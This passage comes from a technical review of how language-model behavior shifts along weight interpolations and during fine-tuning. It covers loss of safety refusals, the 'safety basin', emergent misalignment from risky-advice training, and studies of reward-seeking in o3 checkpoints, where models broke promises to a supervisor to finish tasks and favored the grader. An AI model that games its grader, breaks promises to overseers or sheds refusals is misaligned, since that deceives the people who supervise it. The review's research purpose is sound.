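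A larger step appears at the same place in their safety test, ToxiGen, where a higher score is safer. Gemma's score stayed near 43 up to λ = 0.5, rose to 58.2 at 0.9, then reached 86.4 at 1. Qwen2.5-7B's score stayed between 57 and 61 up to 0.9, then rose to 82.8 at 1. The instruction-tuned model may lose much of its safety as soon as a little of the original model is mixed in. But λ = 1 is also the only one of these points that uses the released instruction-tuned weights directly, so a difference in how the researchers prepared or prompted the merged models could produce the same step. Testing λ = 0.95 and 0.99 with identical settings would help distinguish these explanations.

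Even the change from direct answers to long reasoning can look gradual. *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) interpolated between QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and found that the length of the reasoning changed smoothly. This does not contradict the jump in Qwen3, because both the models and the quantities measured are different. On AIME'25, Wu and colleagues' token counts also rise, fall and rise again rather than jumping from the Instruct value to the Thinking value.

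### Finding a threshold by bisection

If a readout only rises or only falls along the line, bisection (the repeated halving described earlier) is enough to find where it crosses a threshold. Seven evaluations narrow the crossing down to 1/128 of the line. An evenly spaced grid would need 127 evaluations for the same precision.

For example, a logistic curve through the AIME'25 results at λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.5 crosses 50% at about 0.492. Bisection would test 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.438, 0.469, 0.484 and 0.492. On the fitted curve, the true shares at the last two points are 42% and 51%. A small sample could easily put the second below 50%.

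The standard error of a measured share p from n independent answers is

√(p(1−p)/n).

For 100 answers and a share of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Dividing this by the slope of the curve gives the error in λ. The fitted AIME'25 curve rises by about 12 percentage points per 0.01 of λ at its midpoint, so an error of 5 points shifts the crossing by 0.004. A gradual change is much harder to locate. If the share rose steadily from 0% to 100% along the whole line, the same error would shift the crossing by 0.05, and reducing that shift to 1/128 would take 4,096 answers per model.

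Ordinary bisection cannot recover from a wrong reading. On the gradual curve, the model 0.03 above the crossing has a true share of 53%, but a sample of 100 answers falls below 50% about a quarter of the time. When that happens, the developer discards the half of the interval that contains the crossing and runs all later tests in the wrong half. It is safer to stop halving once the readings are within about two standard errors of the threshold, collect more answers from several models on both sides, and fit a curve to all the answers.

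Repeated answers to the same prompt contain less information than answers to different prompts. If Wu and colleagues' 1,920 answers per model were independent, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point. If the choice between direct and explicit reasoning depended almost entirely on the problem, the standard error for a new set of problems would be closer to 9 percentage points, about the same as with 30 independent answers.

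Detecting rare behaviors takes even larger samples. If a model does something harmful in 1% of its answers, a test with 100 answers misses it 37% of the time.

### When the readout goes up and down

Bisection relies on the readout being monotone, meaning it never changes direction. In image classifiers, the training loss is often monotone on the line from the random initial weights to the trained ones, but Lucas, Bae and colleagues systematically produced exceptions by encouraging the weights to move far from their initial values (*Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, 2021). A monotone loss also does not guarantee a monotone behavior readout.

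Wu and colleagues report IFEval accuracy above 80% at both ends of the line but only 68.8% at λ = 0.5. A developer who tested only the two ends against an 80% threshold would have no sign that accuracy falls below the threshold between them.

Hu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B are even less regular. On the straight line, its IFEval score was 43.3% at λ = 0.3, 27.0% at 0.4, 50.1% at 0.5, 32.7% at 0.6 and 56.9% at 0.9. A bisection search for where the score crosses 40% would start at 0.5. Because the score there is above 40%, the search would discard the upper half of the line. It would return one crossing below 0.5 and miss the low scores from 0.6 to 0.8.

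Those swings are too large to be sampling error, which is about 2 points for 500 prompts. They may come from a problem with the evaluation. Hu and colleagues also tried spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line. At λ = 0.6, the two methods' scores differed by 21 points on IFEval but by less than 1 point on each of the other four benchmarks.

Testing a coarse grid of models before bisecting protects against both problems. Testing eleven evenly spaced models would reveal most of the crossings in these examples, and the developer could then bisect the interval around each one.

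### Position on the line and position in training

A behavior can jump halfway along the line but change at a different point in training. In the earlier toy model with two weights, suppose a behavior appears when the second weight reaches 0.5. That happens at λ = 0.5 on the straight line and at a new-data share of 0.909 on the branch of trained solutions. If gradient descent on the new data runs until the second weight reaches 0.993, the behavior appears only 14% of the way through the run, because the weight moves fastest at the start.

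Uneven speed is only part of the difference, because training can also take a curved route. To compare a checkpoint θ with the line, one can calculate the position of the nearest point on it:

λ = (θ−A)·(B−A) / ‖B−A‖².

In the toy model, when the second weight reaches 0.5 during training, the first is already at 0.999. The point on the line nearest to this checkpoint is at λ = 0.75, where both weights are 0.75, so the two still differ in the weight that matters.

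Pandey's experiment is evidence of such a difference in a language model. An interpolated model with a held-out loss of about 2.25 reproduced 7% of the planted strings, while a checkpoint from early in training with the same loss reproduced 71%. If training moved along the line at an uneven speed, and the loss took this value only once on the line, the two models would be the same. Assuming again that the digits are independent, the chance of reproducing each digit would be about 85% for the interpolated model and 98% for the checkpoint.

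The two positions may agree better in some kinds of training. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well a straight line describes each weight's movement over time. It reports that the line explained about 80% of the variation for a typical weight in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the model's answers, but only about 40% in supervised fine-tuning of the same base model. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) shows that checkpoints follow a curve in weight space even in reinforcement learning, although their movement along the main direction of change was nearly proportional to the number of training steps.

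Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, propose that interpolated models resemble checkpoints from training that turns a direct model into a thinking model. They studied the same Qwen3 models as Wu and colleagues and also saw what they call "phase changes" in behavior. The models between the two 4B models worked well, even though the weights of those two differ by 7.9% of the Instruct model's total size, compared with about 0.6% for two pairs of models that others had merged successfully. This makes the proposal plausible but doesn't test it. Wu and colleagues describe the Instruct and Thinking versions as separately trained specialists, so there may be no training run from one to the other to compare with the interpolated models.

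Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis made a more direct comparison by varying the data mixture instead of the training step. For each style, they fine-tuned separate models on mixtures of the two kinds of text and compared them with interpolated models at the same λ. On a scale from 0 to 1, the style scores differed by 0.051 on average, ranging from 0.006 for formality to 0.105 for humor. Interpolation was therefore a good substitute for retraining on these mixtures, but all five styles change gradually. For a readout that changes steeply, even a small mismatch in λ could make a large difference. On the fitted AIME'25 curve, shifting λ by 0.05 from the midpoint changes the share of explicit reasoning from 50% to 91%.

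## Is the loss of refusals abrupt?

Fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals within a few dozen updates. How the refusal rate changes during those updates is less clear, because most researchers have tested models only before and after fine-tuning.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, studied finished models instead of training runs. They moved the weights of four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), each along a random direction. They scaled the direction layer by layer, so that at a distance of α = 0.1 every layer has moved by 10% of its own size. At each of 20 steps, the model answered 80 harmful requests, and a program searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. The attack success rate is the share of answers without such a phrase.

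This rate stayed as low as before close to the original weights, then rose to its maximum almost like a step function further out. Peng and colleagues call the flat region the "safety basin" and found one in all four models. Its shape was similar when they used a second set of requests and when they replaced the keyword search with a classifier model. Test scores in algebra, history and foreign policy changed gradually along the same kind of line. In two of these subjects, the model scored as well or slightly better some distance away from its original weights.

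A random line, like a line between two models, cannot contain a fold, so the edge of the basin must come from a steep readout. The models always produced the most likely next token, so each request stops being refused at a definite distance. The edge is sharp if most of the 80 requests switch at nearly the same distance, which may happen partly because the requests are similar. Exam questions vary more in difficulty, so their switching points should be more spread out and the average score would decline gradually.

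The grid is also coarse. Between α = −0.5 and α = 0.5, each of the 20 steps covers 5% of a layer's size, so refusals could decline gradually within a single step and the loss would still look abrupt.

Some of the models beyond the edge are broken rather than harmful. In one example, Llama 2 fluently complied with a harmful request at α = −0.25, still refused it at α = 0.25, and produced meaningless text at both ends of the line. Meaningless text contains no refusal phrase, so the program counts it as a successful attack. When a model without safety training repeated its instructions, the program wrongly counted their wording as a refusal. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) counts ambiguous answers separately from harmful ones for this reason. It reports that Granite Guardian, a model built to screen for harmful content, went from refusing 85% of 20 harmful prompts to refusing none after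 fine-tuning on harmless data, but a refusal rate of zero does not by itself mean that the model gives useful help with harmful requests.

### What the basin says about fine-tuning

Peng and colleagues summarize the basin with a score called VISAGE, the average of 100 minus the attack success rate over random points with α between −0.5 and 0.5. If one model refuses everything up to a distance of 0.2 and nothing beyond it, and another does the same up to 0.4, their averages over the whole range are 40 and 80. But the printed definition leaves out points where the attack success rate is 100%, so both models score 100. As printed, VISAGE measures a basin's depth but not its width, which Peng and colleagues list as a measure still to be developed.

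The score is meant to predict how easily fine-tuning will damage a model. Llama 2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama 2's attack success rate on 520 requests was 85% and Vicuna's was 89%. The model with the higher score had the lower rate, as predicted, but with only two models the prediction would be right half the time by chance.

The main difficulty is that training does not follow random directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that if refusals depend on d directions out of n, an average of d/n of a random direction's squared length lies along them. With ten such directions and seven billion weights, that is about 1/26,000 of its length. Fine-tuning could move straight along the ten directions and lose the refusals after a far shorter distance. Peng and colleagues recognized the problem and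 instead plotted their training checkpoints, one per epoch, along the line from the original to the fine-tuned weights. *AsFT* (2025) builds a training method on the basin but still defines the basin by random directions.

One of their experiments changes the training mixture, which is closer to varying λ along a solution branch. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to more than 95%. When they added 100 examples of safe behavior, the rate stayed at about 1% or less, even though training lasted twice as long. Nearly all of the change therefore happens between harmful shares of 50% and 100%, but they tested no mixtures in between, so it could be abrupt or gradual.

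### Are refusals stored in a separate part of the weights?

Continuation would be much easier if refusals depended on a few directions of their own, because a developer could follow the weights along those directions and ignore the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its safety-trained version and picked out the directions in which the two differed most. Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained models, either on math problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the weight change that lay along these directions.

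The chosen directions preserved more of the gain in math than random ones did, but they also preserved more of the harmfulness. In a second test, the fine-tuning data were 80% math and 20% harmful answers. Removing the chosen directions from the weight change reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random ones, but it lowered math accuracy more. These directions strongly influence behavior in general, not safety in particular. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced overlapping activations.

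Springer and colleagues found that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They used the Fisher matrix, which measures how much small changes in the weights alter the probabilities a model gives to its answers. For safe answers, a few eigenvalues of this matrix were much larger than the rest. The two results are compatible, since a direction can strongly affect both refusals and math. A developer who monitored only such directions would see a lot of movement unrelated to refusals.

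Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They tested the hybrids on requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, so replacing every weight necessarily takes refusals from none to all. In a pair of models based on Qwen, replacing all the feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals out of 100, while replacing all the attention weights produced 8.

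They then replaced the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, each time adding the block that produced the most refusals:

| Models and requests | 1 block | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen pair, 100 requests | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 | – |
| Qwen pair, 30 requests (TwinPrompt) | 7 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 24 | 19 | – |
| Llama pair, 30 requests (TwinPrompt) | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 21 |
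| Llama pair, 30 requests (AdvBench) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 17 |

Refusals sometimes fell when another block was added to the hybrid, but these dips are weak evidence of a real reversal. With more requests, the largest dip in the table, from 24 to 19, became a smaller one, from 64 to 61. The selection rule also makes dips more likely at the end. At the sixth step of the Qwen series, it can choose whichever of two blocks happened to produce more refusals, but at the seventh only one block is left.

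The Llama pair provides better evidence of a threshold. On the AdvBench requests, Zong and colleagues got one refusal in total when they replaced its eight blocks one at a time, but 17 when they replaced all eight together. In the Qwen pair, the refusals from replacing single blocks add up to between 48 and 60 out of 100, close to the 61 from replacing all of them together. A steep readout is the natural explanation for the Llama result, since the hybrids are not solutions of a training equation. Small effects on the log-odds may have added up, as in the Qwen3 models with only some layers interpolated.

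### Refusals during training

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned chat models on ordinary instructions and answers with no harmful content. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, as judged by another language model, for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Before | Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 |
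|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

With full fine-tuning, almost all of the damage is present in the first column after training, while with LoRA it grows with the number of examples. Each run made five passes over its data in batches of 20 (32 for LoRA), so with full fine-tuning, 100 examples amount to 25 updates and 5,000 amount to 1,250. A drop within the first 25 updates would look vertical on a chart of the longer run, but it could be a steady decline of three percentage points per update. The columns also come from separate runs of different lengths rather than from checkpoints of a single run.

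The number of examples is a poor guide to where the drop occurs, because the threshold may differ greatly between setups. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Llama chat model on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, and measured an attack success rate of 9.8%. Guo and colleagues measured 66.9% with 100 examples from Dolly, but their learning rate was two and a half times as high, they made five passes over the data instead of three, and they tested on different requests.

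Bach and colleagues also found intermediate attack success rates after fine-tuning, between 5% and 18% depending on which examples they selected. These rates do not fit a simple picture in which a model is either inside the basin or outside it. If all requests switched together, the rate should be close to 0% or 100%. The basin also shrank. In Qwen2.5-7B, VISAGE fell from 78.5 to 65.5 with examples whose gradients were of medium size (5.8% attack success), to 57.0 with random examples (12.7%), and to 48.8 with the examples that had the largest gradients (18.4%). A shrinking basin would be a useful warning if it came before the loss of refusals, but these measurements come from the end of training, so they do not show which happened first.

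*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) comes closer to showing the loss as a curve over time. It tracks a small set of directions associated with refusal in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while the model trains on ten harmful examples. The activations along these directions weakened steadily and the directions themselves rotated away from their original position, while the attack success rate rose to about 70% by the end of LoRA training. The loss was fast for so few examples, but it had no visible break. This suggests that the model moved smoothly rather than reaching the end of a branch.

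Springer and colleagues cite one study in which refusals fell sharply within five gradient steps, and others in which models held steady for several steps and then failed quickly.

Checkpoints can also be too far apart to show whether a model acquires refusals abruptly. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested the released checkpoints of OLMo, an open family of language models. The base model refused few harmful prompts, and all four later checkpoints refused nearly all of them. The change happened during the first stage of training after the base model, and there are no released checkpoints from within that stage. The internal direction linked to refusals influenced behavior more in the later checkpoints than after the first stage, so the mechanism kept changing while the refusal rate stayed nearly constant. *SafeEvo* (2026) compared more closely spaced checkpoints of Llama-3-8B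 during safety training and found that the set of components that produce refusals changed gradually from one checkpoint to the next.

### A smooth law for a sudden loss

Springer and colleagues argue that apparently sudden failures follow a smooth curve. In their theory, the first updates of harmless fine-tuning are almost perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety. But the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path, so movement along those directions grows with the square of the training time t. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and therefore with t⁴. At step 50, the damage is about 6% of what it will be at step 100, and at step 25 it is about 0.4%, so a developer who checked the model then would see almost none.

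Fourth-power growth alone is not very abrupt, though. In the same example, the damage rises from 10% to 90% of its final level between steps 56 and 97. The refusal rate would drop within a few steps only if it also responded steeply to the damage.

The printed proof also has a gap. Its estimate of the damage has an error term proportional to the cube of the total distance moved, and this distance grows in proportion to t. Early in training, when the law is supposed to hold, this t³ error is larger than the t⁴ damage the law predicts. The experiments test other parts of the theory, namely whether sensitivity is concentrated and whether weight changes that overlap with the sensitive directions do more harm. With full fine-tuning, the overlap mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the safe ones, but with LoRA it did not. Loss of safety is not inevitable in practice, since two LoRA runs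 on Llama-3.2-3B, one with chat summaries and one with math problems, left the harmfulness score at 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.11 before.

### Curvature and continuous scores

Guo and colleagues measured curvature before and after the loss of refusals. They found that safety training had lowered the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this eigenvalue rose by a factor of 11 in one part of the last layer but continued to fall in the middle layers. For a set of science questions, the largest eigenvalue in the last layer rose by a factor of only 1.2.

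Guo and colleagues did not test for a fold, which would require the smallest relevant eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian. They measured the largest eigenvalue of a different matrix, which cannot have negative eigenvalues. They computed it for refusals rather than for the fine-tuning data, and compared only the models before and after the drop.

The increase may even be a result of the lost refusals. Their version of the Fisher matrix averages the squared gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. If a model chooses between refusing and complying and refuses with probability p, the gradient with respect to its logit is 1 − p. The squared gradient is 0.0001 at p = 0.99 and 0.01 at p = 0.9, a hundred times larger. A model that refuses less reliably thus has a larger Fisher matrix for this reason alone, and safety training would shrink the matrix in the same way. (This does not explain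 why the middle layers became flatter while refusals were disappearing.)

They also computed a continuous refusal score at the first position of the answer by subtracting the highest logit among a set of compliance tokens from the highest among a set of refusal tokens. Fine-tuning turned this score from positive to negative. The refusal logits still rose through the later layers, as they had before fine-tuning, but the compliance logits rose further. So the model still tended to refuse, but a stronger tendency to comply now outweighed it.

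Guo and colleagues copied the last layer's activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of the margin. They present this as further evidence that the last layer is responsible. But a model computes the next token's logits from these activations alone, so copying them was almost certain to restore the margin, wherever in the network the damage was.

Tracking this margin throughout training could help distinguish a steep readout from a real jump, but Guo and colleagues report it only for the models before and after fine-tuning.

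The first token is also not enough to measure refusal. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that a fine-tuned coding model would begin its answer with a refusal. Harmful text often followed even when this probability was high. Small risks add up over a long answer. If a model has a 1% chance of switching from refusal to compliance at each of 50 tokens, only 61% of the answers that start as refusals remain refusals. A continuous score should therefore cover the whole refusal and be paired with a judgment of the complete answer.

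### Sweeps in both directions

The closest study to a two-way sweep tested reasoning rather than refusals. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) varied the strength of direct preference optimization in models with seven billion parameters and reports hysteresis: strong training impaired reasoning, which did not recover when the strength was lowered again. Reasoning may have failed to recover only because training lagged behind the change in strength. The paper also warns that results from a single random seed can be misleading.

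Refusals seem easy to restore. Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% with 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the answer with an apology lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model, without changing the weights. The fine-tuned model therefore keeps much of what it needs to refuse. But training on refusals alone pushes the model strongly toward refusing, so it would restore refusals whether or not there is a hysteresis loop.

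A developer could test whether refusals disappear abruptly by slowly lowering the share of refusal examples in a training mixture that also contains ordinary instructions, then slowly raising it again. This needs no harmful training data.

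## Do broad misalignment and new goals appear at a definite point?

Emergent misalignment is harder to follow through training than the loss of refusals because it appears in answers to harmless questions, such as what the model would do as world leader. A model can become broadly misaligned and still treat harmful requests much as before. Rao, Gong and colleagues tested their misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) and saw no strong signal.

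They wanted to check an earlier report by Turner and colleagues of a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior, with a matching change of direction in the weights of a LoRA adapter. They also wanted to know whether the change could be undone and repeated.

### Cycles of harmful and safe advice

Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs used the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and others used the opposite order. Each phase lasted about 700 steps. One version had a single rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, and another had rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

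The researchers saved the adapter every five steps and evaluated behavior less often. For each evaluation, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score above 50.

Misalignment rose sharply as soon as training on risky advice began. It fell just as fast when training switched to safe advice, with a large drop after only five steps, or 40 examples. The model then stayed aligned through the next risky phase. Taken at face value, this suggests that brief training on safe advice prevented the risky data from misaligning the model again.

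The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues adjusted them so that each had about as many tokens as its risky counterpart, the immunity disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the realigned model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. According to their abstract, the rapid realignment also largely disappeared, but the main text gives no recovery time for the length-matched data.

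The comparison doesn't explain why length matters so much. The model may have learned to write long answers to everything, and long answers may contain more caveats, which would raise the alignment score. If so, part of the sudden recovery was a change in style. Comparing the scores of answers of similar length from before and after the first few safe steps would help check this.

The measurement is also coarse. If the answers to one of the eight questions change from always aligned to always misaligned, the overall misalignment rate rises by 12.5 percentage points.

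### A test for a sudden turn

Rao and colleagues used a test from Turner and colleagues to look for a transition in the weights. Let v_t be an adapter's weights at step t. The test computes the cosine of the angle between v_{t−5} − v_t and v_{t+5} − v_t, which point from the current weights to those five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and 1 if it doubles back. The researchers ignored steps where the weights had moved less than 0.0035, because noise would dominate the angle there.

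In the first risky phase, the rank-1 adapter's cosine had a sudden spike at about step 200. The spike did not coincide with a change in the misalignment rate. The later phases had no such spike, even though the model became aligned again during one of them. Instead the cosine rose and fell many times, and it did so more strongly in later cycles. (The comparison with behavior is looser than it should be, because the plotted cosines come from the rank-1 adapter and the misalignment rates cited beside them come from the rank-32 version. Rao and colleagues do report the same oscillations in every configuration.)

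The test would be a poor detector of bifurcations even if it had tracked behavior better. When the minimum in the earlier cubic example vanishes, the single weight moves from −0.577 to 1.155 without turning, so the cosine stays at −1 throughout the jump. The toy model with two weights has no bifurcation, but gradient descent on the new loss does turn, because the first weight settles ten times faster than the second. With points 0.3 time units apart, the cosine is −0.49 at time 0.3 and back to almost exactly −1 at time 1.

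Noise can produce a high cosine too. If training has settled and the weights only jitter independently around one point, both differences contain the same −v_t, which gives a cosine of about 0.5 in a space with many dimensions. A minimum distance of 0.0035 removes such cases only if the jitter is smaller than that.

Another problem with the rank-32 adapters is that testing each matrix separately may detect a turn that has no effect on behavior, because different pairs of matrices can have the same product. Comparing the products would avoid this.

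### What the cycles say about hysteresis

The experiment neither establishes nor rules out hysteresis, because matching the answer lengths removed the evidence for it. That evidence was a model that stayed aligned on the same data that had once misaligned it, which looked like an extreme case of hysteresis.

The cycles switch between all risky and all safe answers, so the data mixture λ jumps from 0 to 1 and back. This could miss a hysteresis loop like the one in the cubic example, which lies between λ = −0.385 and λ = 0.385. Someone who trained only at λ = −1 and λ = 1 would always get θ = −1.325 and θ = 1.325 respectively, regardless of the order, and would conclude that history made no difference.

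Any hysteresis would have to appear at intermediate mixtures. A more direct experiment would train one misaligned and one realigned model on the same mixture, such as half risky and half safe answers of equal length, until their readouts stopped changing. If the two models ended up behaving the same way at every mixture, that behavior would show no hysteresis. If they still behaved differently at some mixtures however long they were trained, that would be good evidence of two coexisting solutions.

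### Different behaviors change at different times

*Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured hallucination and malicious behavior at every checkpoint while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On flawed medical data, hallucination rose early, and malicious behavior followed about 18 to 22 checkpoints later. On flawed math data, hallucination rose but malicious behavior never appeared, so treating the rise as a warning would have produced a false alarm. The study concludes that misalignment develops gradually and that hallucination could serve as an early warning in some domains.

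One smooth change during training could produce both this lag and the math result, if hallucination and malice each rise steeply at different points along it. For example, if a quantity m grows steadily from 0 to 1 over 100 checkpoints, and hallucination becomes common at m = 0.3 and malice at m = 0.5, then malice lags by 20 checkpoints. If m levels off at 0.4 in math, hallucination appears there without malice.

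A single quantity is probably too simple, though. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior in each of the 104 results. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items and leaves out those from the same domain as the fine-tuning data. It reports each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

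Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. The researchers compared this profile with the usual single score, the share of misaligned answers to eight general questions.

The single score was a good guide to the overall amount of change, with a rank correlation of 0.84. It was a poor guide to which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. If one quantity drove everything, models with the same score should have the same profile. (Many of these pairs involve different base models, which might respond differently to the same underlying change, so this is not a decisive argument.)

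Behavior could also change even when the single score was zero. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a single score of 0.00 but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, and training on wrong math answers gave 0.00 with a shift of 0.31 in deception. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, at rates of 46% to 70%. From a starting rate of 60%, a shift of 0.31 means an increase to about 72%.

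Domingues and colleagues tested finished models, so their results don't show when each behavior changed. But the results show that a developer who plotted the single score against the training step could see a flat line while deception was rising. Similarly, in continuation, two different solutions can appear at the same height on a bifurcation diagram whose vertical axis is a single misalignment score.

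### How the readout moves the transition

The point at which misalignment seems to appear depends on the cutoff as well as the choice of behavior. Suppose the average alignment score of a model's answers falls steadily from 90 to 10 over 800 steps, with the individual scores spread evenly around the average. Half the answers count as misaligned at step 600 if the cutoff is 30, but at step 400 if it is 50, even though nothing special happens in training at either step.

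The curve can also depend on whether incoherent answers are counted. If 60 of 100 answers are coherent and 12 of those are misaligned, the misalignment rate is 12% of all answers or 20% of the coherent ones. In Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Domingues and colleagues tested, the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Research groups that use different denominators could therefore draw quite different curves for the same run.

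The prompts can make the difference between seeing a transition and seeing none. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three models on nothing but harmful advice, in which every prompt asked the model to enclose its answer in a pair of tags. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, without and with that formatting request:

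| Model | Medical advice | Financial advice | Sports advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0 / 22.8 | 16.25 / 40.00 | 2.50 / 25.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 / 13.0 | 13.75 / 21.25 | 1.25 / 8.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 / 12.2 | 6.25 / 32.50 | 2.50 / 26.25 |

In the medical case, a developer who tested every checkpoint with ordinary prompts would have found almost no misalignment. Rewording the request roughly halved Qwen's misalignment rate, to between 10% and 11%. Test prompts can therefore reveal the misalignment without matching the trigger exactly, but they have to be close to it.

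Any statement about when misalignment appears therefore has to specify the behavior, the prompts and the cutoff. If all reasonable choices gave nearly the same training step, that would be evidence of a real transition in the model. Existing results suggest that the step varies with these choices, although no study has compared many readouts on closely spaced checkpoints of a single run.

### Reward-seeking during reinforcement learning

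A new goal is harder to measure than a new behavior because different goals can produce the same actions. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes highly scored answers more likely. A model that tries to get high scores, called a reward-seeker, will act like a model that tries to do what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

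Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. They fine-tune two copies of a checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set implies that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implies the reverse. If the copy trained on the first set then favors finishing the task over honesty more than the other copy does, beliefs about what the grader rewards are influencing the model's behavior.

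They applied this to saved checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, in a run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the percentages of broken promises, each from about 300 trials, with the gap also converted to log-odds:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
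|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The gap grew about fivefold on both scales, so the growth is not an artifact of measuring in percentages. But two checkpoints are too few to tell whether it grew steadily or all at once.

A second set of measurements covers more of the run. Højmark and colleagues taught the checkpoints that the grader and another authority, such as users, preferred different coding styles. The gap in log-odds, averaged over 14 coding tests, trended upward from early to late in training. As a control, they also tested pairs of authorities that did not include the grader, and those gaps stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The upward trend was therefore not just a result of late checkpoints being more easily influenced by documents in general.

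These results look more like gradual growth than a threshold. But the trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and averaging across tests could hide abrupt changes in individual ones, just as averaging refusals over many prompts can.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, for reward-seeking to develop. A negative result from one before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish slow growth from a threshold that the model never reached.

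Training that directly rewards cheating strengthens the tendency to favor the grader. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift in favor of the grader was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests. This comparison, too, covers only the model before and after training, with no measurements in between.

### How a trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This framework is meant to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause.

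In separate work, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact equation for the change in a trait from one update to the next. Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let T be its average over the model's answers. Let ω be the factor by which an update changes an answer's probability. After the update, the average of s is the old average of ωs. Because probabilities add up to 1 before and after, the average of ω is 1. The change in T is therefore

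ΔT = average(ωs) − average(ω) × average(s) = Cov(ω, s).

So the trait spreads if training makes the answers that show it more likely, whether or not the reward depends on the trait. This is the selection part of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A further term, average(ωΔs), covers cases where an answer's score changes during the update. It is zero for a trait that depends only on the text of the prompt and answer.

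For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the equation becomes

ΔT = p(1−p)(ω₁ − ω₀),

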